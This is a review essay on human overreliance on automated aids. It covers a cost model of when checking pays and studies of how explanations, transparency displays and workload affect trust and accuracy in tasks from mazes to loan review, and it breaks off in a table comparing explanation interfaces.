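Calling someone complacent implies that they should have checked more often, but few people could check everything and still do the rest of their job. A missed error doesn't by itself show that the person was careless. Whether they checked too little depends on what a check costs and what it could be expected to achieve. A simple model is that a check pays when

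chance of error × chance of catching it × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose that each wrong recommendation the reviewer accepts takes 10 minutes to correct later. The aid is wrong 20 percent of the time, and a quick check, which is less reliable than going through all the bank statements, catches 70 percent of its errors. Each check then saves 0.2 × 0.7 × 10, or 1.4 minutes, on average. A three-minute check would take longer than the time it saves, but with a one-minute check, the reviewer would spend 100 minutes over 100 applications to save an average of 140.

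If the aid improves until it is wrong only 5 percent of the time, the benefit falls to 0.35 minutes per check, and neither check saves as much time as it takes. The reviewer would spend 100 minutes on one-minute checks to save 35 minutes. This is why rare errors are hard to catch, even for attentive people who know the errors exist.

The model also implies that a more accurate aid can lead to more missed errors. The one-minute check saves time only when the aid is wrong more than about 14.3 percent of the time. If the aid is right on 85 applications in 100, the reviewer checks them all and catches 10.5 of the 15 errors on average, missing 4.5. If it is right on 86, the reviewer stops checking and misses all 14. Checks and rework together take 140 minutes with the better aid, compared with 145 with the worse one. Real reviewers don't know the error rate this precisely, and would check less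 as the aid improved instead of stopping at a threshold. But some of the benefit of a more accurate aid will usually be lost because reviewers check less.

The bank would be unhappy with that result, because the 10 minutes of rework are only the reviewer's share of the loss. A bad loan costs the bank money, and a wrong refusal may deprive an applicant of a home. If the bank values an avoided error at 60 minutes of the reviewer's time, the one-minute check is worth 2.1 minutes even at an error rate of 5 percent. A choice that is sensible for the reviewer is then careless from the bank's point of view, and changing what the bank rewards may fix this.

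The model leaves out several other things:

- A check can go wrong. If it leads the reviewer to overrule 5 percent of the right recommendations, and each of those also costs 10 minutes, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.05 × 10, or 0.4 minutes. The net benefit at the 20 percent error rate drops from 1.4 minutes to 1.0, and the one-minute check only breaks even.
- The chance of error differs between cases. At the error rates used earlier for self-employed and salaried applicants (36 and 4 percent), a check is worth 2.5 minutes for the first group and 0.3 for the second.
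- People have to estimate the error rate, and they learn about it largely by checking. A reviewer who has stopped checking may not notice when the rate goes back up to 20 percent, so an occasional check can be worth making even when it doesn't pay on the case in hand.
- Minutes differ in value. A minute during a rush may cost the reviewer more than a minute of rework next week, and a tired reviewer may find the same check harder.

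Workload affects the decision to check the aid mainly by making the reviewer's time more valuable. If the reviewer counts each minute of a busy afternoon as one and a half, the one-minute check counts as 1.5 minutes and is no longer worth doing, even though the aid has not changed.

### Testing the cost of an explanation with mazes

If people weigh effort in this way, an explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier, and otherwise have little effect. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). They suspected that explanations had failed in earlier experiments because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, checking an AI's list of calories for each ingredient in a meal is about as hard as working out the calories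 from a photo yourself.

Participants had to say which of a maze's four exits the path from the start led to. The mazes were easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50). A simulated AI suggested an answer and was right 80 percent of the time. People in pilot studies got 83.5 percent right without it, so blindly following the AI offered no advantage. Some participants saw only the suggestion, some also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and some saw the path written out beside the maze as a list of directions ("left, left, up"). When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

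Overreliance was the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted. Someone who ignored the AI and guessed among the four exits would match a wrong suggestion a quarter of the time, so chance matches inflated this measure less than they would for approve-or-refuse decisions.

Without explanations, people overrelied on the AI more in medium mazes than in easy ones. The main effects on overreliance are listed below in the units of a statistical model, not percentage points. Each estimate has a 95 percent credible interval, the range that probably contains the true value.

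| Change | Mazes | Reduction in overreliance | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a highlighted path | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Adding a highlighted path | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Adding a highlighted path | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted instead of written path | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Highlighted instead of written path | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

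The highlighted path clearly reduced overreliance only on the hard mazes, where tracing the route unaided takes the most work. It also made people's answers more accurate on those mazes. On the easy mazes, the interval is wide enough to include a sizeable effect in either direction, although Vasconcelos and colleagues concluded that the path made no difference. The result on the medium mazes leans towards a benefit. The written directions contained the same path but did no better than the suggestion alone at any level of difficulty.

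In a small follow-up on hard mazes, the display turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong suggestion. This shows that people will reject an answer they can see is wrong, but the design isn't realistic, because software that can detect the crossing could correct the path without asking anyone.

The last study measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants chose between earning 100 credits for a maze with only the suggestion and earning less for one with an explanation. The software adjusted the lower payment until the two options seemed about equally good. People gave up 17 more credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones, and 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written explanation. Nineteen credits were worth only about two cents, so the amounts were small, but the preferences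 match the behaviour in the other studies.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice, but most of their comparisons also fit a simpler explanation. People may have accepted more wrong answers on hard mazes because they tried to check them and couldn't. A bigger maze takes more effort to check, but the check is also more likely to fail because it is easier to lose the path. Similarly, a highlighted path reduces the effort of looking for an error and also makes the error easier to find. The bonus is better evidence for choice, because 50 cents makes a right answer worth more without making the maze any easier, and people responded by accepting fewer wrong answers.

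It is less clear how far the results apply to the explanations a bank might use. A path through a maze is close to a proof, because anyone who follows it to the end knows whether the answer is right. A feature chart can show that debts counted heavily against an applicant but give the reviewer no way to tell whether refusal is correct. Reading the chart might take only ten seconds, but checking the recommendation would be as hard as it was without the chart. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also note that their explanations were perfectly accurate and the stakes were low.

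They also mention a study in which clinicians said they had no time for feature-based explanations of individual predictions, and asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation. In terms of the model, the clinicians wanted a better estimate of the chance of error, which they could get once and use for every patient.

### Trust and automation use under load

Workload may also affect how people learn from an aid's successes and failures. *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (*Human Factors*, 2026) presents evidence that load affects some of the ways trust changes but not others.

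Workload could do more harm if it affected learning selectively than if it slowed learning in general. With a general slowdown, a busy reviewer would take longer to reach an accurate level of trust. But if workload kept the reviewer from noticing the aid's failures while successes went on raising trust, the reviewer would end up trusting the aid too much. Missing successes while still noticing failures would lead to disuse. Predicting whether busy people will overrely therefore requires knowing how workload affects learning from successes and from failures.

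Ranes and colleagues found that trust did not predict how long army aviators used automation. The four tasks in the study were monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. Each aviator did four trials of about five minutes, and the automation was 70 percent reliable in half of the trials and 90 percent reliable in the rest. Aviators could turn it on themselves or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance dropped.

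The aviators' use of automation varied with the task and their workload, but the automation's reliability did not predict it. They chose to turn automation on in 59 of 68 cases for managing resources, 51 for tracking, 25 for communications and 24 for monitoring systems. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high. Workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they accepted prompts and 15.9 when they didn't.

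Using automation improved the aviators' scores by about one point for every extra 10 percent of the time it was on. Automation use was almost unrelated to the workload they reported. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the automation did some of the work, but the aviators kept monitoring it. Alternatively, automation may have reduced workload while aviators with a high workload used more of it, so that the two effects cancelled out. The study can't separate these effects because the aviators chose when to use automation. Either way, a designer can't assume that people who hand over a task will have attention to spare for explanations of how the automation is doing it.

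Patton's experiments suggest that people respond to how hard a task feels. In a warehouse task with two levels of difficulty, people used automation equally often at both. In a task with four levels, where people identified hostile ships, use differed between the easiest and the hardest. In a third experiment, perceived workload influenced use, as did changes in the difference between people's trust in the automation and their self-confidence.

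### Where the two accounts disagree

The attention and cost accounts both predict that people will check less when they are busy and when the aid is usually right. The 1993 experiment can't distinguish between them. The cost account also predicts that people with nothing else to do will watch the gauges closely, because they lose nothing by it. It can also explain the effect of variable reliability, because an aid whose reliability keeps changing is more worth watching than one whose reliability is constant.

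The two explanations differ on whether a larger reward helps an overloaded person. If people skip checks because checking isn't worth the effort, a larger reward should make them check again and neglect some other task. If people miss errors because they have run out of attention, the reward should help much less. The effect of the bonus in the maze study supports the first explanation, but those participants had only one task, so the result might not hold for a pilot.

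The accounts also differ on people who do look. The cost account is about whether a person decides to check. Under the attention account, a person can open the bank statement, look at the line that contradicts the aid, and not take it in because they are thinking about the next case. A log of clicks would record that as a check. An experiment could distinguish a decision not to look from a failure to notice if it varied both workload and reward, and recorded what people looked at as well as which errors they caught.

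The right kind of explanation depends on which of these is happening. If the loan reviewer skips checks because they take too long, a note that points to the doubtful payslip could make a check quick enough to be worth doing. For a controller who is watching a map and has stopped looking at the aid's panel, the note would have to appear on the map, because the controller would miss even a short note on the panel.

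## Displays that show what automation is doing and why

Transparency is the extent to which a display shows an automated aid's state, reasons and expected results while the aid works. An explanation of a single output is narrower because it gives the reasons for one result, usually after the aid has produced it. For example, when a loan-review aid starts copying income figures from the wrong column of a payslip, there is no recommendation to explain yet. The reviewer could still catch the error if a display showed which column the aid was reading, why it picked that column and what total it expected.

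The two overlap in practice, because many transparency experiments ask people to accept or reject one recommendation after another. But the idea of transparency comes from a different job, in which an operator supervises a machine for hours and may have to take over from it.

### Situation awareness

Such an operator needs situation awareness, which the researcher Mica Endsley divided into three levels. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for the Australian defence department, illustrates them with a military pilot:

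- Level 1 is perception. The pilot sees three enemy aircraft and notes where they are.
- Level 2 is comprehension. From their spacing and location, the pilot works out what they are trying to do.
- Level 3 is projection. The pilot predicts whether they will attack.

The operators at Three Mile Island had the readings (Level 1) but did not understand that their cooling water was turning into steam (Level 2).

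A common way to measure situation awareness is to freeze a simulation without warning, hide the screen and ask participants what was happening in it. Researchers can check the answers against what the simulation was doing, whereas a trust rating has no right answer.

### One robot display at three levels

Chen and colleagues' 2014 Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model sets out what a display should show so that people have situation awareness of the automation itself. Level 1 covers the automation's current state, goals and planned actions. Level 2 adds its reasoning, including the constraints it is working under. Level 3 adds the outcome it expects and how uncertain that outcome is.

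Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, built a display on this model for a soldier who keeps track of a small robot vehicle moving with the squad. They tested three versions, each with more information than the last:

1. The basic version showed the vehicle on its route, with four icons for its sensors, battery, mechanical condition and communications. Each icon was green, yellow or red.
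2. The next version added coloured areas to the map. Red areas meant likely shelling, radio jamming or rough ground, and green areas meant the opposite. A soldier who saw the mechanical icon turn yellow could now see that the vehicle had just crossed rough ground.
3. The full version added a second set of icons for the vehicle's expected condition at the end of the route. It also used the opacity of the coloured areas to show whether a hazard was certain.

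Forty-five students each monitored one version of the display and answered questions about the vehicle. When asked why its resources had dropped, they scored 31 percent with the basic version, 86 percent with the second and 79 percent with the full one. The improvement over the basic version is unsurprising because it did not show the hazards. On four questions that all three groups could answer from their displays, the groups averaged 78.2, 78.4 and 76.0 percent. The students learned what the extra graphics showed but did not become more aware of anything else.

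Workload ratings averaged 38 with the basic version, 37 with the second and 41 with the full one. These differences could easily be due to chance, but with only 15 people per group, the study could also have missed a moderate increase in workload. Trust rose during the session only in the group that used the second version.

Chen and colleagues suggested that someone short of time might need only the proposed action and its expected result, rather than all three levels. Nobody had tested this when Bhaskara wrote the review.

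### Why transparency might cost nothing

More information normally takes more effort to read, so it may seem odd to expect better reliance with no increase in workload. The argument for this goes roughly as follows:

1. People who cannot see what an automated system is doing have to work it out, for example by checking several instruments.
2. A transparent display does this work for them, which improves their situation awareness.
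3. With better situation awareness, they can tell when the system is wrong, and they can take over faster when it fails.
4. Reading the display takes no more effort than working out the same information, so workload does not rise.

Slides in NASA's online academy compare automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it stands. The more of a job people hand to automation, the more they gain while it works and the worse they cope when it fails. The slides present transparency as a way to help people cope with these failures by supporting their situation awareness.

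The fourth step is the weak point because a display saves effort only if operators would otherwise have worked out the same information themselves. Operators who didn't need the information just have more to read.

### What the reviews found

Of the five studies Bhaskara reviewed, the one by Mercado and colleagues best supports the argument. Participants directed unmanned vehicles and chose between two plans, one of which an automated system recommended. The figures below come from the acceptance and rejection rates that Bhaskara reports.

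| Display | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 45% | 31 points |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 33% | 54 points |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 19% | 70 points |

Workload ratings did not differ between the displays. If every study had come out like this, there would be little left to argue about.

Other studies found that extra information could do harm. In an experiment by Wright and colleagues, people guided a convoy and received suggestions to change its route. Adding a reason, such as dense fog, made them accept fewer wrong suggestions. Also showing when the fog was reported cancelled this benefit, perhaps because it is hard to know how to interpret an hour-old report. Only one of the five studies measured situation awareness, which is meant to explain why transparency works. In that study, predictions of the outcome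 improved comprehension and projection, but the advantage disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty.

Later reviews are more favourable. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) cites a review by van de Merwe and colleagues and a newer one by Bhaskara and colleagues, both of which concluded that transparency generally helps. It also describes a 2023 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) by Sargent and colleagues, which found a large benefit for accuracy, a medium benefit for speed and better situation awareness. The meta-analysis also found that transparency made people depend more on automation, which is not always an improvement.

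In another, less encouraging meta-analysis, *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency may still have an effect, since an average over ten studies with very different displays and tasks can easily be too uncertain to show it. The two meta-analyses may also have counted different things as transparency. Sargent and colleagues included confidence ratings, raw data and instructions given before the task, and we have no reason to expect all of these to work equally well.

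### Choosing an uninhabited vehicle

A series of Australian experiments avoids some of this variety by using nearly the same task each time. The participant chooses which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it, and the weights of these scores differ between missions. Hazards on a vehicle's route change its scores. An aid called the Recommender does the calculation and proposes a vehicle, and the participant accepts the proposal or picks the other vehicle.

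In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) describe a less transparent version of the display that showed the Recommender's final scores as bars. The more transparent version also showed which hazards the Recommender had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each. If a storm adds 14 minutes to a vehicle's journey but the Recommender adds only 10, the 14 appears on the map and the 10 above the bar, so a participant who compares them can catch the error.

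The 193 participants had up to 60 seconds per mission. With the more transparent display, they decided faster and more accurately and reported lower workload. The display also stopped people from rejecting good advice when the Recommender was right only 65 percent of the time. But when the Recommender was right 90 percent of the time, the display did not stop them from accepting its rare bad advice, perhaps because even an easy check doesn't seem worth making when errors are that rare.

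Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students 25 seconds per mission, with advice from a Recommender that was right 75 percent of the time. Greater transparency again led to faster decisions and lower workload ratings, though the effect on workload was small. Students accepted more of the right advice but did not reject more of the wrong advice. They became better at telling right advice from wrong, but also more inclined to agree with the Recommender overall.

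That result is odd, since the display made the Recommender's errors visible. One possible reason is that when the Recommender overlooked a hazard, that hazard's symbol was missing from the graph, and people may not notice a missing symbol unless they check the map hazard by hazard. This is conjecture, since the experiment did not record where people looked.

Tatasciore and colleagues also told half the participants whether the Recommender was "highly" confident (90 percent) or "somewhat" confident (60 percent). On low-confidence missions, these participants rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, and their overall accuracy did not improve.

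Pharmer and colleagues found no benefit from confidence estimates either, in a task where students used an aid to help them steer a ship away from a collision. Students did seem to benefit from being told beforehand that the aid took into account the rule to pass behind the other ship. They followed its advice more often and steered more safely than participants in an earlier study. Instructions like this take no attention during the task. However, the aid in the earlier study had not used the rule, so people may simply have found the new advice easier to agree with.

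### Less time, more risk and a warning to be careful

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft tested whether transparency, if it saves effort, helps most when time is short. They gave people either 25 or 12 seconds for each vehicle decision. Less time made decisions worse and raised workload. Transparency improved accuracy but did not offset the harm from time pressure. Someone with 12 seconds may not have time to read a detailed graph, even a useful one.

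In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) varied how much money was at stake in each decision. Participants could check the automation's advice with a calculator, for a small financial penalty. When more was at stake, they checked more, rejected more wrong advice and reported higher workload, as the cost account predicts. Greater transparency led them to check less but did not change accuracy or workload.

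Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit, and in their experiment it was, since people saved time without losing accuracy. Less checking would be more worrying in a job where the same mistake can affect both the display and the advice. If the loan aid misreads a payslip and shows a neat calculation based on the wrong figure, a reviewer who relies on the calculation instead of opening the payslip will miss the error.

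A system can also warn people when their trust seems wrong. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), some participants in the vehicle task received feedback whenever their trust was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The feedback did not make their use of the advice more accurate or add to the benefits of transparency. Greater transparency improved accuracy, speed and workload with or without the feedback.

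*The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) found that transparent displays improved accuracy for people with better control of their attention but not for people with poorer control. An average improvement can therefore hide a group of users whom the extra information does not make more accurate.

### Twenty-four Army aviators

A US Army experiment appears to contradict most of this. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, had 24 aviators do four simulated tasks at once: responding to warning lights, answering radio calls, tracking a target and balancing fuel tanks. Automation could take over any of the tasks but performed them imperfectly. A computer model estimated each aviator's workload from moment to moment. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the system either suggested automating a task or automated it directly. When the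 estimate fell below a lower limit, the system either suggested returning a task to the aviator or returned it directly.

The transparent display had an extra panel on the right with a graph of the estimated workload, the limits and controls for adjusting how the system made its choices. The other display, called opaque, had only the switches for turning automation on and off. Each aviator did a ten-minute run with every combination of display and handover.

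Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display raised workload, with a large effect (η² = .35, meaning the display accounts for roughly 35% of the variation in the scores). They recommend opaque displays and voluntary handovers as the default in flight.

The evidence for higher workload is much weaker than that number suggests. The figure comes from a composite of ten measures, including performance, heart activity, pupil size and ratings. NASA-TLX scores averaged about 61 with either display, and aviators' ratings during the task did not differ reliably either. After correction for the number of tests, the displays differed reliably on only two of the ten measures, multitasking efficiency and how well people responded to the warning lights.

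Moreover, the published averages for those two measures contradict the text, which reports that transparency made both worse. Multitasking efficiency, where higher values are better, averaged 0.76 and 0.83 with the panel and 0.62 and 0.64 without it. Responses to the lights were also slightly better with the panel.

The results for situation awareness have a similar problem. According to the text, projection was better with the opaque display, but the average projection scores were higher with the transparent one (0.72 and 0.54, compared with 0.21 and 0.36). Comprehension scores were higher with the opaque display, as the text reports.

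Either the averages or the conclusions must have the direction wrong. Vogl and colleagues combined their measures using principal components analysis, in which the direction of each component is arbitrary and easy to misread. This may have caused the error, though this is a guess. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the experiment is poor evidence that transparency increases workload.

According to Vogl and colleagues, aviators' trust depended mainly on whether they chose to hand tasks over to the automation. This choice had a large effect on a composite trust score (η² = .34), while the effect of the display could have been chance (p = .098). The trust questionnaire showed no reliable difference. The only single measure that did was how much aviators looked at the fuel task while it was automated: 12 and 14 percent when they had chosen to hand tasks over, and 18 and 33 percent when the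 system had taken them.

Vogl and colleagues interpret less looking as more trust. A simpler explanation is that an aviator who may get the fuel task back without warning needs to know the state of the tanks, whatever they think of the automation. Comprehension was also better when handovers were voluntary, but one of the questions was which tasks the system had recently automated. People who had switched the automation on themselves would find that easier to remember.

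### Accounting for the conflict

So the disagreement may come partly from an error in one report. But the Army conclusion could still be right, and the two kinds of experiment differ enough that both results are plausible.

| | Vehicle experiments | Army experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Usually one | Four at once |
| Time | 12 to 60 seconds per decision | Ten-minute runs, with 5 seconds to respond to each light |
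| Extra information | How the aid calculated its advice | Estimated workload and the limits for switching automation |
| Use of that information | Judging whether the advice is right | Seeing why and when the system suggests or makes a handover |
| Workload ratings with more transparency | Lower or unchanged | Unchanged |

The most likely reason for a difference seems to be what the displays showed. Participants in the vehicle task had to combine scores, weights and hazards, and the transparent display did some of that arithmetic for them. The aviators did not need to calculate their own workload, so the panel saved them little effort. It also did not show whether the automation was managing the fuel well. This explanation fits the weak fourth step in the argument for transparency, but it is conjecture because no experiment here compared the two kinds of content in the same task.

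The number of tasks may also matter, because reading a side panel competes visually with watching lights, a moving target and fuel tanks. Having several tasks is probably not enough to reverse the benefit of transparency, though, since Tatasciore and colleagues cite an earlier vehicle experiment with additional tasks in which transparency still improved accuracy and did not raise workload. Time limits don't explain much by themselves either, since transparency still helped people who had 12 seconds. However, the vehicle task pauses for each decision, while an aviator who studies a panel is neglecting another task.

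Where the information appears could also matter. Skraaning and Jamieson (2021), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments on plant control. Transparency improved performance in the two experiments with automation of individual components, but not in the third, where the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays. The separate displays may have been the problem, as they may have been for the aviators, but the automation's role also changed. Separating the effect of the displays from that of the role would require an experiment that showed the same information about the same automation, once within the task display and once on a panel beside it.

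## Explanations of machine-learning predictions

Most experiments on explainable AI involve a simpler situation than a cockpit or a control room. A model makes one prediction, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, and the display gives reasons for it. Researchers have asked whether such explanations raise trust, whether they improve decisions and, much less often, how much work they add. An explanation can have any one of these effects without the others, so we can infer little about decisions or workload from a rise in trust.

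### A small rise in trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it. A correlation of that size accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in trust. The results varied between studies much more than chance would produce, so 0.2 is an average over explanations that raised trust a good deal and others that hardly affected it.

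The correlation doesn't show that explanations improve calibration, because more trust is an improvement only for people who trusted the system too little. An explanation that calibrated trust perfectly might not raise average trust. For example, if the loan aid is right on 80 recommendations in 100, an explanation might move one reviewer's expectation from 70 to 80 and another's from 90 to 80. Both would then be calibrated, but average trust would stay the same and the correlation would be zero. Atf and Lewis did not compare trust with the accuracy of the systems, so their analysis can't show whether the extra trust was deserved. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, who point out that a model people can understand may also give them reasons to distrust it.

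An experiment with car prices suggests how extra trust can do harm. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than 15,000 dollars. Everyone gave a first answer and then received a model's advice. About half also saw a chart of the features behind that advice. The model was 98 percent accurate, so the researchers altered some of its input data to make it fail.

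People who saw the charts found the system more transparent. Those who found it more transparent were more confident in its competence and held it more responsible for the outcome, and people with these attitudes switched more often from a right answer to a wrong one. After accounting for these attitudes, however, people who found the system more transparent made fewer such switches. The charts may therefore help people notice errors but also make them less inclined to look for them.

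However, only the charts were assigned at random. Matschak and colleagues measured trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the 12 decisions, so people who had often followed the model may have rated it highly to justify doing so.

### Small gains over the prediction alone

The best summary of how explanations affect decisions is a meta-analysis by Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. It covers 33 experiments in which separate groups, with and without explanations, sorted cases into categories such as genuine and fake reviews. Haag expressed the effects in standard deviations, which measure how much people's accuracy varies.

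People who had an AI's predictions and explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no AI. Most of that benefit came from the predictions, since adding explanations improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations over predictions alone (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If loan reviewers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that improvement amounts to slightly less than one more correct decision per 100 applications.

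Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, which rises when, for example, researchers leave many participants out of the analysis or don't describe how they assigned people to groups. The effect of explanations was 0.05 in low-risk experiments, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. The low-risk result is compatible with no benefit (the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.14). Only four experiments were high-risk, so something else about them could explain their larger effects, but excluding them reduces the overall effect to 0.07 and makes it compatible with zero.

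The average effect was still small, at 0.10, after Haag removed the five most unusual estimates. Removing them also eliminated most of the disagreement between experiments.

The type of explanation made no clear difference. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, example-based explanations 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The types may still differ, because the estimate for counterfactuals is so uncertain that they could help or harm by a fifth of a standard deviation. Haag interprets the result to mean that a type of explanation can suit one task and not another. This is plausible, but the analysis didn't test how well each explanation suited its task.

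Haag also couldn't account for the AI's accuracy, because most of the studies didn't report it in a usable form. The average of 0.09 could therefore have arisen because people got slightly better at recognising errors, or because they agreed more often with AI systems that were more accurate than they were.

### Persuasion and overload

Two papers from 2021 suggest why explanations often disappoint. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al.) used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, including judging whether reviews were positive and answering questions from a law school admission test. Many earlier experiments had used an AI that was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made participants agree with it more often looked like an improvement. When the two are equally accurate, the person has to know when to follow the AI for them to do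 better together than either would alone.

People with the AI's advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. An explanation of this kind is an argument for one answer, and readers who can't judge the argument independently may trust the answer just because it comes with an explanation.

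Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a different problem in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw only the model's estimate, while others also saw how much weight it gave each feature, so they could in principle redo the calculation. People who saw the weights of a model with only two features were better at predicting its estimates, but they did not follow those estimates more closely. People who could see the weights were also worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers think the likely explanation is information overload, in which people who are busy with the numbers pay less attention to what is odd about the apartment.

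People may accept too many wrong predictions because an explanation persuades them or because it overloads them, and these problems need different remedies. Cutting an explanation from eight numbers to two may reduce overload, but a short explanation can be just as persuasive as a long one. A designer therefore has to find out which problem is the cause.

### Workload by form of explanation

Few experiments on explanations measure workload. One exception is *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), in which 288 people each decided eight loan applications. Some had no AI. The others saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its stated accuracy, either alone or with one of four forms of explanation: similar applicants, a feature chart, a rule or counterfactuals. After each decision, participants rated its difficulty from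 1 to 7. Cau and Spano call this rating cognitive load, but a single question captures less than NASA-TLX.

The clearest effect came from the confidence score. High confidence lowered the difficulty ratings by about 0.4 points and made people follow the AI more. It did so even when the AI was wrong. On the two loans where the AI was confident and wrong, 73 and 85 percent of people followed it, and they rated these decisions 3.4 and 3.3 for difficulty. The two loans where it was confident and right got 3.3 and 3.1. A low rating may therefore mean that people saw no reason to think further, which is the last thing the bank wants when the AI has made a mistake. (People had also been told that the AI was 83 percent accurate, but it was right on only five of these eight loans.)

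None of the explanations improved accuracy by the standard Cau and Spano set for their main analysis, although counterfactuals came close. From a follow-up analysis, they concluded that counterfactuals increased reliance and made decisions feel easier when the AI was right. Their figures suggest a better result, that counterfactuals helped people reject wrong predictions. The results they rely on show how much the effect of counterfactuals differed between right and wrong predictions. Read in the standard way, the accuracy figures show a benefit of 0.87 (in the units of the statistical model) when the AI was wrong, and a benefit 0.84 lower, or almost zero, when it was right.

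The difficulty ratings are ambiguous in the same way. Counterfactuals may have made correct predictions easier to judge or incorrect ones harder, and only the first would reduce workload. Only about 48 people received each form of assistance, so all of this needs testing in a new experiment.

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, had 24 security analysts decide whether alerts were real threats, using four kinds of explanation in turn. Counterfactual explanations were clearly the most demanding of the four.

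| Explanation | NASA-TLX score | Accuracy | Seconds per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 37.5 | 65% | 18.4 |
| Two or three sentences of text | 42.1 | 71% | 16.7 |
| Counterfactual, with sliders | 58.3 | 78% | 21.2 |
| Confidence, with text on request | 49.6 | 82% | 19.1 |

People found counterfactuals the most demanding explanations to use, but were more accurate with them than with text or a confidence display alone. This fits the idea that some of the effort of reading an explanation is useful. However, people were at least as accurate with a confidence display combined with optional text, and found it less demanding, so some of the extra effort with counterfactuals was unnecessary.

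These numbers come from a very small study of 24 participants, half of them graduate students, who each saw only four alerts with each kind of explanation. Nobody worked without explanations, so the scores can rank the four displays but can't show how much workload any of them added to a prediction shown alone. The study's "trust calibration" scores are ratings from a trust questionnaire, and Rajhans did not compare those ratings with the AI's accuracy.

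The two studies used the word "counterfactual" for quite different displays. Cau and Spano showed three altered versions of the application with the changes highlighted, which people only had to read. Rajhans provided a panel that people could open to try out changes with sliders. Much of the workload may come from operating the display, in which case the type of explanation would poorly predict how demanding it is.

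*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) describes another small experiment, in which eleven expert air traffic controllers and ten trainees saw an algorithm's proposals for keeping aircraft apart. One display showed only the proposed route changes. The other added a heat map of the alternatives the algorithm had tried, with safe areas in green and dangerous ones in red.

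An EEG-based workload index was lower with the heat map, but the display accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in the index. Controllers also said they were more willing to use the heat-map version. In interviews, though, the experts preferred the plain display and warned that the heat map could clutter the screen and hide important information. Cartocci and colleagues did not measure how good the controllers' decisions were. The lower index could mean that controllers understood a proposal sooner, or that they examined it less closely.

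### Explanations on request

A designer who doesn't know which explanation a person needs could let them ask. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who each decided ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Four of the five groups could consult several kinds of explanation, including feature charts and counterfactuals. Of these four, one used a dashboard, two used a scripted chat with buttons, and one could type questions to an assistant built on GPT-4. One of the two scripted chats steered people towards the facts they had named as reasons for their first decision.

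The table uses the two ratios introduced earlier. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the rate of switching to right advice, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is the rate of resisting wrong advice.

| Interface | Agreement with AI | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 74% | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 86% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 65% | 34 |
| Scripted chat | 89% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 67% | 52 |
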